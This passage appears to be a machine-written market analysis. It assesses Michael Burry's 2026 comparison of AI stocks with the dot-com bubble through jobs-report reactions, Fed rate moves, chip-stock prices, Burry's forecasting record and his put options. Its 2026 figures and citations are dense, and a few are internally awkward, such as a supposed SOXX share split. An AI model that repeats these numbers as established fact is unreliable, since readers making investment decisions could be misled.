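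### Why good news about jobs can sink stocks

More hiring means more customers with money to spend, which raises expected profits. It can also push up wages and prices, and the Federal Reserve may then raise interest rates to bring inflation down. According to WTOP (2026), a strong jobs report on 11 February 2026 improved the outlook for profits but made a rate cut less likely.

The dividend formula used earlier for uncertain growth can show both effects:

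share value = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate)

A strong jobs report can raise a share's price, lower it or leave it unchanged, because it can raise both expected growth and the return investors require. A share that will pay a $1 dividend next year is worth $20 if the required return is 10% and dividends are expected to grow 5% a year. If a strong report raises expected growth by 0.1 percentage points and the required return stays at 10%, the share rises 2%, to $20.41. If higher interest rates also raise the required return by 0.1 points, the share stays at $20. If they raise it by 0.2 points, the share falls 2%, to $19.61.

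In *The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News* (2005), Boyd, Hu and Jagannathan found that stocks usually rise on news of higher unemployment when the economy is growing and fall on it in a recession. Investors mostly read the news as a sign of lower interest rates during an expansion and of lower profits during a recession. The economy spends more time growing than shrinking, so bad news about jobs is usually good for stocks.

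Stocks' response to economic news also changes over the course of an expansion. In *Fearing the Fed*, Elenev, Law, Song and Yaron (2024) measured price changes in short windows around economic releases. They found that good news lifts stocks most when the economy is weak and investors don't expect the Fed to raise rates. As the economy strengthens and rate rises come closer, the response shrinks towards zero.

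These reversals can cancel out in the regression. Suppose that in a slump, payrolls beat forecasts by 100,000 once and fall short by 100,000 once, and that the same happens in an inflation scare. In the slump, the S&P 500 gains 1% on the good report and loses 1% on the bad one. In the inflation scare, it does the opposite. The index has moved 1% in response to every report, but a regression on all four gives a b of zero. *Stock Prices, News, and Business Conditions* (McQueen and Roley, 1993) found this pattern: stocks seemed hardly to respond to economic news until strong and weak economies were analyzed separately.

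Traders can also change their minds about a jobs report within a morning, and closing prices may not show their first reaction. The 11 February report showed 130,000 new jobs, well above forecasts, and stocks jumped at first. Sosnick (2026), in *Jobs Not Bad, and Indexers Hoodwinked by SPX*, joked that traders had a "heads I win, tails I win" decision tree, in which weak jobs numbers meant rate cuts and strong ones meant profits. By noon the gains were gone, and the S&P 500 closed less than 0.1% lower.

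### 8 May 2026

On the morning of Burry's post, the Labor Department reported that employers had added 115,000 jobs in April, nearly double the median forecast of 62,000. Unemployment held at 4.3%. Hourly pay rose 0.2% over the month, less than the 0.3% forecasters expected, according to Torres, so investors saw stronger hiring without higher inflation. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell from 4.41% to 4.36% (Daily Herald, *US stocks rise to records after a solid jobs report*, 2026). The S&P 500 gained 0.84% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.71%.

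A strong jobs report and falling yields should both lift stocks, and the index did rise. But the gain was concentrated in technology companies, which doesn't fit a reaction to jobs and yields. The Miami Herald reported a 2.7% rise in the technology sector, while the Dow rose only 0.02%. The index's gain therefore doesn't refute the claim that investors ignored the jobs report.

The jobs report of 4 October 2024 had a more typical effect. Hiring was surprisingly strong, the S&P 500 rose 0.9%, and banks and cruise lines led the gains because their profits depend heavily on the economy (ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 10/4/2024* (2024)). On 8 May 2026 the leaders were Micron and Sandisk, whose profits depended on demand from AI data centres. Torres wrote that stocks were climbing before the opening bell and that the jobs report "added fuel". He thought investors were buying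 technology shares because they saw them as less sensitive to interest rates and the economy. That supports Burry's view that AI was the main force that day.

The same morning's record-low consumer sentiment reading is weaker evidence for him. Forecasters already expected a record low of 49.5, down from 49.8 in April, and the actual figure was only 1.3 points lower, so it gave investors little new information. The survey also showed that consumers expected less inflation than they had a month earlier, which was good news for anyone worried about interest rates.

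### 5 June 2026

Four weeks later, stocks fell steeply after an even stronger jobs report. Employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, compared with forecasts of about 85,000, and unemployment was still 4.3%. The S&P 500 lost 2.64% and the Nasdaq Composite 4.18%. The SOX fell 10.3%, its worst day since March 2020, and Reuters put the loss in chip stocks at more than $1 trillion.

Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported that traders raised the odds of a rate increase at the Fed's December meeting from about 50% to 71%. The Labor Department had also revised earlier months' hiring sharply upwards, so the hiring news was stronger than the headline surprise alone. If investors had stopped caring about data, stocks should not have reacted to any of this.

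The sell-off has two other possible explanations besides the jobs report. One is the disappointing guidance that Broadcom, a chip designer, gave late on Wednesday 3 June. According to *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath* (Ma, 2026), the sell-off began with Broadcom, and Friday's jobs report made it worse. Thursday's trading gives some idea of the effect of Broadcom's news alone. Broadcom fell 12.6%, and the SOX was down nearly 6% in the morning but finished only 2.2% lower. The S&P 500 rose 0.4% and the Dow climbed 1.7% to a record (WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/4/2026* (2026)). Investors were moving money out of chips and into banks and health care.

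On Friday the selling spread. The Russell 2000 index of small companies fell 3.5% after gaining 1.5% the day before, and the equal-weighted S&P 500 fell 1.5%. The jobs report is the obvious candidate to explain the change.

The other explanation is crowding, in which many investors own the same shares and rush to sell them together. Ohsung Kwon, a strategist at Wells Fargo, told Reuters that the day was "more driven by positioning rather than fundamentals" because chip stocks were "way overbought". Some analysts had suggested earlier in the week that investors would sell large technology stocks to raise cash for SpaceX's listing.

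Bond market data support Kwon's view. The ten-year Treasury yield rose only 0.055 percentage points on Friday, to 4.532%. Adding that to the required return in the dividend example lowers the share's value by 1.1%. For such a small change to cause a 10.3% fall, the gap between required return and growth would have to be about half a percentage point, which would value the share at about 200 times its next yearly dividend. Utilities and property companies usually fall when yields rise, but they gained 0.8% and 0.7%.

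The jobs report probably set off the broad fall on 5 June, which contradicts the claim that data had no effect. But crowded positions probably caused most of the losses in chip stocks, so the 2.64% loss greatly overstates how much the S&P 500 would normally respond to a surprise of that size.

### Jobs reports from May to December 2026

The table gives payrolls as the Labor Department first published them. It omits the report released in October.

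| Report | Payrolls | Forecast | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | +115,000 | +62,000 | +0.8% | +1.7% |
| 5 June | +172,000 | About +85,000 | −2.6% | −4.2% |
| 2 July | +57,000 | Higher | Flat | −0.8% |
| 7 August | −23,000 | +80,000 | +0.6% | +1.3% |
| 4 September | +162,000 | +53,000 | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| 6 November | +165,000 | +59,000 | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 December | −6,000 | +85,000 | −1.5% | −2.4% |

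Fitting the event-study equation to the six reports with exact forecasts gives b = −0.1% per 100,000 jobs. The surprise explains less than 1% of the variation in the S&P 500's returns. At first sight, this fits Burry's claim that stocks did not respond to jobs reports.

But with six observations, the 95% range for b runs from about −2.0% to +1.8%. That includes no response and a strong response in either direction, so the regression can't show whether stocks ignored the reports. The individual days are more informative.

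On 7 August 2026, the S&P 500 rose to a record after the Labor Department reported a loss of 23,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected a gain of 80,000 (CBA Newsroom's *S&P 500 hits record high as weak jobs data eases rate fears* (2026)). Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) named the report as the day's main catalyst. The odds of a September rate increase were 44% that day, down from 67% shortly before, according to Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* for the following week. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, gained 1.1%, so the rally wasn't limited to AI stocks.

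On 4 September the surprise was almost the same size in the other direction. Employers had added 162,000 jobs, compared with a consensus forecast of 53,000, according to Stock Focus Report's *After the Bell*. The S&P 500 fell 0.4%, and the two-year Treasury yield climbed to 4.37% as traders saw a greater chance of a rate increase (La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/4/2026* (2026)). This fall on good news, like August's rise on bad news, is consistent with Boyd and colleagues' work on expansions.

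(The Labor Department also revised July's loss of 23,000 jobs to a gain of 21,000, as LPL's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026) reports. The August record therefore followed a figure that turned out to have the wrong sign.)

On 6 September 2024, a weak jobs report made investors worry about the economy, and the S&P 500 fell 1.7% (ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 9/6/2024* (2024)). Broadcom and Nvidia led that fall too, so the jobs report wasn't the only cause. The contrast with August 2026 still fits the research, because investors feared a slowdown in 2024 and rate rises in 2026.

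On other days, news about jobs and news about AI moved stocks in opposite directions. On 2 July, slower hiring led traders to reduce their bets on a rate increase, and seven out of ten stocks in the S&P 500 rose. But the index finished flat because chip stocks fell (Newsday (2026)). Sandisk fell 14% and Micron 7%. Trading Economics' *US Stocks Diverge at the Close* (2026) lists among the day's developments a statement by Meta that it might sell spare computing capacity, a sign that chips might not be in short supply.

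By November, AI news was affecting the index more than even a large jobs surprise. The report of 6 November showed 165,000 new jobs against a forecast of 59,000, and traders put the chance of a December rate increase at 77% (Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points as Tech Stocks Rebound*). The Dow fell 0.5%, but the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.1% because AI stocks recovered from a two-day rout. JC Post's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026) attributes that rout to fears that Democrats' midterm victories would slow data-centre construction.

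By contrast, the jobs report of 4 December showed that payrolls fell by 6,000. Bond yields fell as traders cut the number of rate increases they expected in 2027 from three to two. The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported during the day that most stocks outside technology were rising, including housebuilders and retailers, which benefit from lower rates. But Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its accounts. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cited media reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. The S&P 500 lost 1.5%.

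Stocks outside AI generally reacted to jobs reports as a worried bond trader would expect, while AI stocks followed news about AI. The S&P 500 combines the two groups, which can make it look as if the whole market ignored the jobs reports.

### The Fed's change of direction in 2026

The changing response also fits the change in Fed policy. On 8 May traders expected the Fed to leave its main rate unchanged for the rest of the year, so investors could welcome a good jobs report without fearing a rate increase. By mid-June investors thought the Fed would probably raise rates in 2026 to fight inflation (WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/18/2026* (2026)). Three Fed officials voted for an immediate increase at the late-July meeting, according to Ringside's *Post-Bell* (2026).

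Interest rate expectations swung back and forth with each data release. In mid-August, after mild inflation figures, traders expected no rate increase until spring 2027 (LPL's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026)). But the Fed had raised rates at least once by 6 November, when Morningstar's *Dow Jones Top Markets Headlines at 7 PM ET* (2026) said recent data pointed to "another rate increase in December". By 4 December, traders put the odds of that increase at about 95%, and the ten-year yield was 5.02%.

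The November report also raised the possibility that stock prices could influence the Fed. Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Kiplinger that the Fed might hold back if the AI sell-off got worse. AI stocks had become important enough to the economy that their prices could affect interest rates, which makes it harder to say that the market and the economy were unrelated.

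### Jobs Fridays before the dot-com peak

The six jobs reports between October 1999 and March 2000 look at first like good evidence for Burry's claim. The index moves below are based on closing levels, and the payroll numbers are again the first published figures.

| Report | Payrolls | Compared with forecasts | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 1999 | −8,000 | Far below | +1.4% | +0.9% |
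| 5 November 1999 | +310,000 | Slightly above | +0.6% | +1.5% |
| 3 December 1999 | +234,000 | Close | +1.7% | +2.0% |
| 7 January 2000 | +315,000 | Well above | +2.7% | +4.2% |
| 4 February 2000 | +387,000 | Well above | Flat | +0.8% |
| 3 March 2000 | +43,000 | Far below | +2.0% | +3.4% |

Stock prices seemed unrelated to the jobs reports, at least in direction. The Nasdaq Composite rose on every report, whether hiring was strong, weak or ordinary. The S&P 500 gained an average of 1.7% on the two very weak reports and 1.3% on the two very strong ones.

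Investors in late 1999 were watching for inflation, which partly explains how stocks reacted to the jobs reports. Wages mattered as much as the number of jobs, and pay rose only slightly in the November and December reports, so strong hiring looked harmless. Hurricane Floyd had distorted the payroll figure published in October. The jump in stocks on 7 January 2000 was partly a rebound from the sell-off in the first week of the year.

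The size of the gains also suggests that investors didn't ignore the reports. The Composite rose an average of 2.1% on these six Fridays, compared with about 0.5% on an average day between 1 October and 10 March. Investors may have been relieved each month that the report contained nothing bad enough to make the Fed act faster, though six days are too few to prove it.

Minute-by-minute data give better evidence than daily figures. *Real-Time Price Discovery in Global Stock, Bond and Foreign Exchange Markets* (Andersen, Bollerslev, Diebold and Vega, 2007) examined how stock futures responded to US economic news between 1998 and 2002. Good economic news tended to push stock prices down while the economy was growing, including in the last months of the bubble, and to push them up during the 2001 recession. Investors were responding to economic news throughout, but much of their response was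 not visible in the daily figures.

The largest market moves on days of economic reports came after the peak. On 14 April 2000 the Labor Department reported that consumer prices excluding food and energy had risen 0.4% in March, twice what forecasters expected. The Nasdaq Composite fell 9.7% that day and the S&P 500 fell 5.8%. As on 5 June 2026, the market was already in trouble before the report. The Composite had fallen on each of the previous four days, and many investors who had borrowed to buy shares were having to sell.

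Bad news about jobs lifted stocks on 2 June 2000. Payrolls had risen by 231,000, but the government had hired more temporary census workers than that, and private employers had cut jobs. Investors concluded that the Fed might be nearly finished raising rates. The Nasdaq Composite gained 6.4% and the S&P 500 gained 2.0%.

Those two days show that technology stocks could react sharply to data, but they stand out because the moves were so large, so they don't show that the reaction had grown since the peak. The Composite also rose on the jobs Fridays of April and May 2000, which made nine gains in a row on jobs Fridays, six before the peak and three after it. An investor looking for this kind of indifference would have seen it both before and after the peak.

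### Technology stocks and the rate rises of 1999–2000

The case that technology investors ignored the Fed is stronger than the case that they ignored jobs reports. The Fed raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point on 30 June, 24 August and 16 November 1999 and on 2 February and 21 March 2000, then by half a point on 16 May, to 6.5%.

Between 29 June 1999 and 10 March 2000, the Nasdaq Composite rose 91%, while the S&P 500 rose 3% and the Dow fell 8%. Fast-growing companies soared while old-economy companies such as banks, retailers and manufacturers struggled. By the dividend formula, higher interest rates should have hurt the fast-growing companies most, because more of their value comes from profits many years away.

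The Nasdaq Composite rose by between 0.5% and 3% on the day of each of the Fed's six rate increases, and the S&P 500 rose on five of those days and was flat on the other. These daily moves are weak evidence because the Fed had prepared investors for most of the increases, so they contained little surprise. To measure how stocks react to a rate change, a researcher has to remove the part investors expected, as with a jobs report.

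In *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?*, Bernanke and Kuttner (2005) used the prices of futures on the Fed's rate from 1989 to 2002 to separate expected rate changes from unexpected ones. They found that an unexpected quarter-point cut raises the stock market by about 1%, while an expected one has almost no effect. Technology and telecommunications stocks responded about one and a half times as strongly as the market. When the Fed made a surprise half-point cut on 3 January 2001, the Nasdaq Composite rose 14% in a day and the S&P 500 rose 5%.

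Technology investors did care about interest rates, but in 1999 their enthusiasm for the internet raised prices by far more than higher rates lowered them. A stock can lose 5% of its value to higher rates and still double if investors decide the company will dominate its industry.

AI investors behaved similarly in the summer of 2026, but Fed policy in May 2026 differed from Fed policy in early 2000. The Fed had raised rates four times by the Composite's dot-com peak, starting more than eight months earlier. When Burry wrote, it had not yet started raising them, so May 2026 was closer to the spring of 1999 in this respect.

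### Indifference as a sign of the last months

Stock prices moved on economic data in both periods, contrary to the claim that they don't. Burry's claim that news about AI mattered more is better supported. For AI stocks, the jobs reports of July, November and December support it, as does the pattern of gains on 8 May.

That claim would be true of most markets, with some other subject in place of AI. An investor in 1995 or 2013 could also have said, with some justification, that jobs weren't the reason stocks were rising. In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), Cutler, Poterba and Summers could explain no more than about a third of the variation in decades of US stock returns with economic news. Many of the largest one-day moves they examined had no obvious cause.

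The remaining claim, that share prices had become detached from the economy, describes 2026 better than 1999–2000. At the dot-com peak, share prices were too high, but the economy was doing very well. Employers were often adding more than 300,000 jobs a month, and consumers were unusually cheerful. In 2026 the S&P 500 set records while households were very unhappy, including one in August on the morning of a report that employment had fallen.

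Such a gap can be rational. Shares are claims on profits, which were growing fast in 2026, and many of those profits come from abroad. The Daily Herald reports that Monster Beverage, one of the companies that beat forecasts that week, made about 45% of its sales outside the United States. AI could also widen the gap if it lets companies earn more while employing fewer people. Adams thought AI was already "weighing on some types of white-collar jobs" by November.

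If that explanation is wrong, and profits eventually depend on customers who have jobs and confidence, the gap is a reason to think stocks were overpriced. That would support Burry's claim that the market was a bubble, but not his comparison with the last months of 1999–2000, when no such gap existed.

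## When the rally would end: forecasts and what followed

Burry and Paul Tudor Jones both compared the market of early May 2026 with the dot-com bubble, but Jones thought the peak was a year or two away. As of 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite's highest close was on 6 October, five months after Burry's post. That fits Burry's timing better than Jones's, although the index needed to rise only about 14% to set a new record.

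### Two forecasts from the same week

Jones told CNBC on 7 May that the AI bull market had "another year or two to run", as Jain (2026) reported in *Paul Tudor Jones Draws Apple II Parallel For ChatGPT, Claude Code*. The market reminded him of 1999, about a year before technology shares peaked, and he had recently bought more AI stocks, according to investingLive (2026).

Jones based his forecast on the length of earlier booms. He said the productivity gains from the personal computer and from the commercial internet each lasted four to five and a half years. A boom of that length starting with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would end between November 2026 and May 2028. But two booms are a small sample, and a different starting date would give a different answer. Jones had also said "It feels exactly like 1999" in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Seven months later, the peak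 he imagined was still not much closer.

Jones expected the rally to end badly. Raghunath (2026), in *Michael Burry Warns of Dot-Com Bubble Repeat*, quotes him imagining another 40% rise and then "breathtaking kind of corrections". Burry broadly agreed with him about the danger but was betting against AI stocks, while Jones was buying them.

The two forecasts overlap slightly, since Burry allowed that the rally might last up to a year. Later, on 5 August, he thought it "possible we are near a major top" (Kollmeyer, *The S&P 500 just hit a new high*). In mid-October he expected a major peak within nine months, or by July 2027 (Duprey (2026), *Michael Burry Says Stocks Could Peak Within 9 Months*).

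The evidence Burry cited in August shows that a historical match is little help in predicting when a rally will end. The S&P 500 had just risen 5% in four trading days to a new high. Jonathan Krinsky of BTIG found that this had happened only three other times in 30 years. The first was on 23 April 1999, 11 months before the index peaked, and the second was on 21 March 2000, three days before the peak. The third was on 9 November 2020, more than a year before the decline of 2022.

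### What an early seller gave up

The table shows the value over time of $10,000 invested in the Nasdaq Composite on 10 March 1999, one year before the peak. It excludes dividends, which were tiny.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Value of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 1999 | About 2,400 | $10,000 |
| 30 September 1999 | 2,746 | $11,400 |
| 31 December 1999 | 4,069 | $17,000 |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | $21,000 |
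| 14 April 2000 | 3,321 | $13,800 |
| 29 December 2000 | 2,471 | $10,300 |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114 | $4,600 |

An investor who sold $10,000 of the index at the start missed $11,000 of gains by March 2000. The index did not fall back below the selling price until 20 December 2000, 21 months after the sale. By October 2002 the seller had roughly $11,500, including interest from Treasury bills, which was about two and a half times as much as someone who had held on.

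Most of the missed gain came at the end. The Composite rose only 14% between March and September 1999, then 84% in a little over five months. If May 2026 had matched the start of October 1999, shares were about to have their best months, and Burry's comparison would have given a trader who could sell quickly a reason to buy.

Selling too early costs less than betting on a fall too early. An investor who borrowed and sold $10,000 of the index in March 1999 would have needed $21,000 to buy it back a year later. That $11,000 loss would have exceeded the original stake, and few brokers would have let the investor hold the position until 2002.

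### Burry's record as a forecaster

In his post of 10 May, Burry claims to have been right in 2000, in 2007 and in 2019, "helped by COVID". He also claims to have been right about the fall in meme stocks (shares that became popular on social media) in mid-2021 and the run on US banks in 2023. Of every other time he supposedly predicted a crash, he writes, "I had said nothing at all", and he says reporters had misread his regulatory filings.

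That complaint has some basis. Large US fund managers disclose certain holdings every quarter, and they report an option at the value of the shares it covers, not the price they paid for it. A manager who spends $20 million on puts covering $1 billion of shares therefore appears to have a $1 billion position. In August 2023, Fortune (2023) inferred from such a filing that Burry was "seemingly betting against Wall Street".

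But Burry leaves out other public warnings he made. In 2021 he warned of "the greatest speculative bubble of all time in all ...", according to the Irish Times' *AI bubble?* (2025). In 2022 he suggested that the S&P 500 could fall below 1,900, but its eventual low was about 3,500. Just before the Federal Reserve raised rates on 1 February 2023, he posted the single word "Sell". The S&P 500 gained nearly 3% in the next two days and he deleted his account, according to Fortune (2023). In March he wrote, "I was wrong to say sell," as *Michael Burry vs SPY and QQQ* reports. The index was at about 4,077 when he posted "Sell" and at 7,399 on 8 May 2026.

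Independent tallies disagree, largely because they use different periods:

- Charlie Bilello, chief market strategist at the investment firm Creative Planning, selected warnings from 2019 to 2023. Buying the S&P 500 after each would have earned an average annualised 34% over six months, Business Insider reported. That is about 16% in actual gains over the six months, although The Irish Times gives it as 34%.
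- The investor Adam Khoo tracked Burry's predictions from 2015 and found that markets mostly did not follow them, according to *Folly of Forecasts, Big Short Edition* (2023).
- The newsletter Market Mood searched archived posts from September 2021 onwards and checked the S&P 500 a week after each. It found that Burry was "usually right when he says something bearish".

The period Market Mood covers includes the long decline of 2022, when a pessimist could be right in many weeks by luck. A week is also too short to test a claim about the last months of a bubble. Bilello chose which warnings to count, and US shares usually rise over six months anyway. An older tally covered by Business Insider took 15 years of forecasts from news articles, which Burry says have attributed false predictions to him.

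Burry's investing went better than his warnings. *Michael Burry vs SPY and QQQ* reports that his fund returned 14.0% a year over the ten years to 6 October 2023, compared with 11.8% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and 17.5% for a Nasdaq-100 fund. He says he has mostly owned shares for almost his whole career, so an early warning didn't have to ruin him. His record is a reason to listen to his analysis of particular companies, but it gives little support to his forecasts of when a rally will end.

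### The bet against chip stocks

Burry deregistered his firm in late 2025, so information about his later trades comes from his own posts, as INDmoney notes. By 27 April 2026 he had bought put options, expiring in January 2027, that gave him the right to sell the chip fund SOXX at $330 (Suresh, 2026, *Michael Burry Says SOX 'Will Return To Earth'*). He bought more SOXX puts in early May, along with puts on Nvidia and a Nasdaq-100 fund, according to Stocktwits.

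Burry disclosed the strike and the expiry date but apparently not the price he paid. Judging by the level of the SOX on 23 April, SOXX was then worth about $450 a share. By 8 May it was at $520. For each share the options cover:

profit at expiry = the larger of ($330 − SOXX price) and zero − price paid for the put

SOXX had to fall 36.5% from $520, to below $330, by mid-January for the puts to be worth anything at expiry. If they had cost $15 a share, Burry would have needed a 39% fall, to below $315, to make money. At $250, he would have made a $65 profit on each $15 spent. He could also have profited by selling the puts before expiry if SOXX fell steeply early on, even if it never reached $330. But the puts bought in April probably lost value as SOXX climbed in May and June.

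On 5 August Burry still held SOXX puts and was also shorting the fund's shares. In mid-August Moadel (2026), in *Michael Burry Ramped Up His Bets Against Micron and the QQQ ETF*, described Burry's bets against Micron and the Nasdaq-100 as losing money. By mid-October Burry had moved almost all his bearish bets into Nasdaq-100 puts expiring in April 2027 and puts on SMH, another chip fund, expiring in June. Duprey reports that he kept longer-dated puts on Palantir and Oracle and closed the rest, presumably including those on SOXX.

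Even the autumn crash in chip stocks did not bring SOXX down to $330. The fund closed at $137.60 on 4 December, but the SOX had fallen only about 20% since 8 May, so SOXX had apparently split three for one. Without the split, the price would have been about $413. With six weeks left, SOXX needed to fall another 20% before the January puts would pay anything at expiry.

The new puts have a similar problem. If the market peaked at the end of Burry's nine-month window, in July 2027, both the Nasdaq-100 and SMH options would already have expired, and he could lose everything he paid for them even though he was right about the peak.

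Burry (2026) had warned readers about this himself in *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026*. He distinguishes between holding extra cash in an expensive market and betting on a fall, which he calls "a highly risky activity". Someone who sells a borrowed share can gain at most 100%, if the price goes to zero, but the possible loss has no limit. Cutting losses quickly prevents ruin but can lead to repeated small losses, or "death by a thousand cuts".

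An investor who buys puts can lose no more than their price, but repeated losses add up. An investor who spends 5% of a portfolio on puts every six months, and sees them all expire worthless, loses 19% of that portfolio in two years. If the crash then comes, the investor profits overall only if the next set of puts gains more than the earlier ones lost.

Burry writes that his bet against housing came with "a fairly concrete timeline". Many risky home loans had low starting rates that would jump after two or three years, so an investor could use the contracts to estimate when borrowers would get into trouble. His AI bets lack that advantage because no similar schedule determines when investors lose faith in AI stocks.

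### Why investors who see a bubble may stay in it

Brunnermeier and Nagel concluded that the hedge funds that rode the technology bubble apparently knew it was one. Stanford GSB's *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks* describes the reasoning, in which even an investor who is sure a share is overpriced may refuse to bet against it while others seem likely to keep buying.

In 2003, Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier published a model of why such a bubble can last. In their model, professional investors discover the bubble one after another. None has enough money to burst it alone or knows how many others have noticed it. Prices collapse only when enough investors sell at about the same time, and until then anyone who sells misses further gains. Griffin and colleagues concluded that the institutional selling of March 2000 fitted this model.

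A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let p be the chance that the bubble bursts in the next month, g the monthly gain if it doesn't, and L the loss if it does. Holding on has a positive expected return when

(1 − p) × g > p × L

If shares are rising 6% a month and would lose 50% in a crash, holding on pays as long as p is below about 11%. With a constant 11% chance each month, the average wait for a crash is about nine months. An investor could be certain that the market was a bubble, expect it to burst within a year and still have a reason to own shares. (The calculation ignores risk. Someone who couldn't afford to lose half their savings should sell much sooner.)

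Fund managers who stay out of a rally can also lose clients before it ends. Julian Robertson, who ran the hedge fund group Tiger Management, correctly judged that technology shares were in a bubble and refused to join the rush into them. His returns suffered, clients withdrew their money, and on 30 March 2000 he announced that he was closing his funds, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq Composite's peak.

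Burry wrote in May that even if these rallies seemed to have further to go, investors who held on were betting that they could get out near the top, Jain reported. Hedge funds as a group did that reasonably well in 2000, but they did it by trading one stock at a time. Their success doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the market's peak.

### Prices from June to December 2026

The SOX kept rising for six weeks after Burry's post, then fell steeply. The Nasdaq Composite rose much less and peaked later.

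| | Nasdaq Composite | SOX |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 26,247 | About 11,700 |
| Record close | About 27,600 (6 October) | 14,635 (22 June) |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 9,362 |
| Change, 8 May to record | About +5% | About +25% |
| Change, record to 4 December | About −12% | −36% |
| Change, 8 May to 4 December | −8% | About −20% |

The first big fall came on 5 June, when the market was already crowded and the Composite lost 4.2% after a strong jobs report. The SOX still reached its record 17 days later, although the fall had looked like the start of the reversal that Burry had predicted.

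Chip stocks then lost 20.6% in July, but the wider market recovered. On 4 August the S&P 500 closed at 7,736.52, its first record in 42 trading days. The Composite was at 26,584.99, about 1% above its level on the day of Burry's post, and it reached a record on 6 October, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

The autumn decline began with company results. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, reported that Alphabet fell 13% on 29 October after its search advertising grew more slowly. Intel fell 29% the next day after forecasting a long slump in computer sales. Each stock had its worst day on record, and the Composite had its worst month in more than a year.

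On 5 November the Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about higher interest rates and the returns on AI spending, as well as the election's threat to data-centre construction. The SOX lost 12.25% that day and another 10.73% on 20 November, according to *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026).

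The SOX lost 25.26% over October and November. This was the first time since 2008 that the index had fallen more than 10% in each of two consecutive months, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). Similar pairs of declines had occurred early in a bust (2000), late in one (2002) and outside one (2004). Even after this fall, the index was up 33% for the year.

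After stocks fell again on 4 December, Xinhua reported the Composite at 24,186.78 and the S&P 500 at 7,297.07, only 1.4% below its level on 8 May. Selling the S&P 500 on Burry's warning would have avoided almost no loss so far, while selling chip stocks would have avoided a loss of about a fifth.

### Two months after each high

On 4 December 2026, 59 days after the 6 October high, the Composite was down about 12%. That was less than half its decline over the same period after the dot-com peak of 10 March 2000. On 8 May 2000, 59 days after that peak, it closed at 3,669, down 27%, and it had been down 34% in mid-April.

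This doesn't rule out a similar bust, because the dot-com decline was uneven. By 1 September 2000, after a summer rally, the Composite was only 16% below its peak, and most of its loss was still to come. A 12% fall can also happen without a bust. The Composite fell 24% between December 2024 and April 2025, and was back at a record by late June.

### What an October peak would show

Burry's phrase will have been accurate if the Composite never closes above its October 2026 record, or doesn't for many years. His post came 151 days before that record, and the final months of the dot-com bubble, counted from 1 October 1999, lasted 161 days. The SOX, the index he cited that day, peaked only 45 days after his post. Jones's forecast of another year or two would then have been wrong for both indexes.

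If the market peaked in October, its final rise would still have been much smaller than in 2000. The Composite rose about 5% in the 151 days after Burry's post, compared with almost three-quarters in the 151 days before 10 March 2000. The chip index came closer to a final surge, gaining 25% by 22 June.

Good timing would not prove that his reasons were right either. In May he named Iran, oil and private credit as possible triggers, but in November investors were worried about an election, data-centre permits, interest rates and disappointing results. He was closest on credit, since Reuters reported that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, the chip-rental company, had reached a record. Judging by past run-ups, chip stocks had about a one-in-four chance of peaking within five months, so one success is weak evidence of skill, especially from someone who had warned so often.

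Later prices could overturn this result. If the Composite closed above about 27,600 in 2027, Burry's post would have come at least seven months before the peak, longer than the final surge of the dot-com bubble lasted. A record after mid-May 2027 would fall outside even the year he allowed and would fit Jones's forecast. The result for chip stocks is harder to overturn, because the SOX would have to rise 56% from its 4 December level to set a new record.

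A lasting peak without a crash would also count against Burry, because he predicted a "complete reversal" of the Nasdaq-100, which had risen 27% from its March low of about 22,980. The index was near 26,900 on 4 December, according to the prices on Ehsan's page, and would have to fall another 15% to undo that rally.
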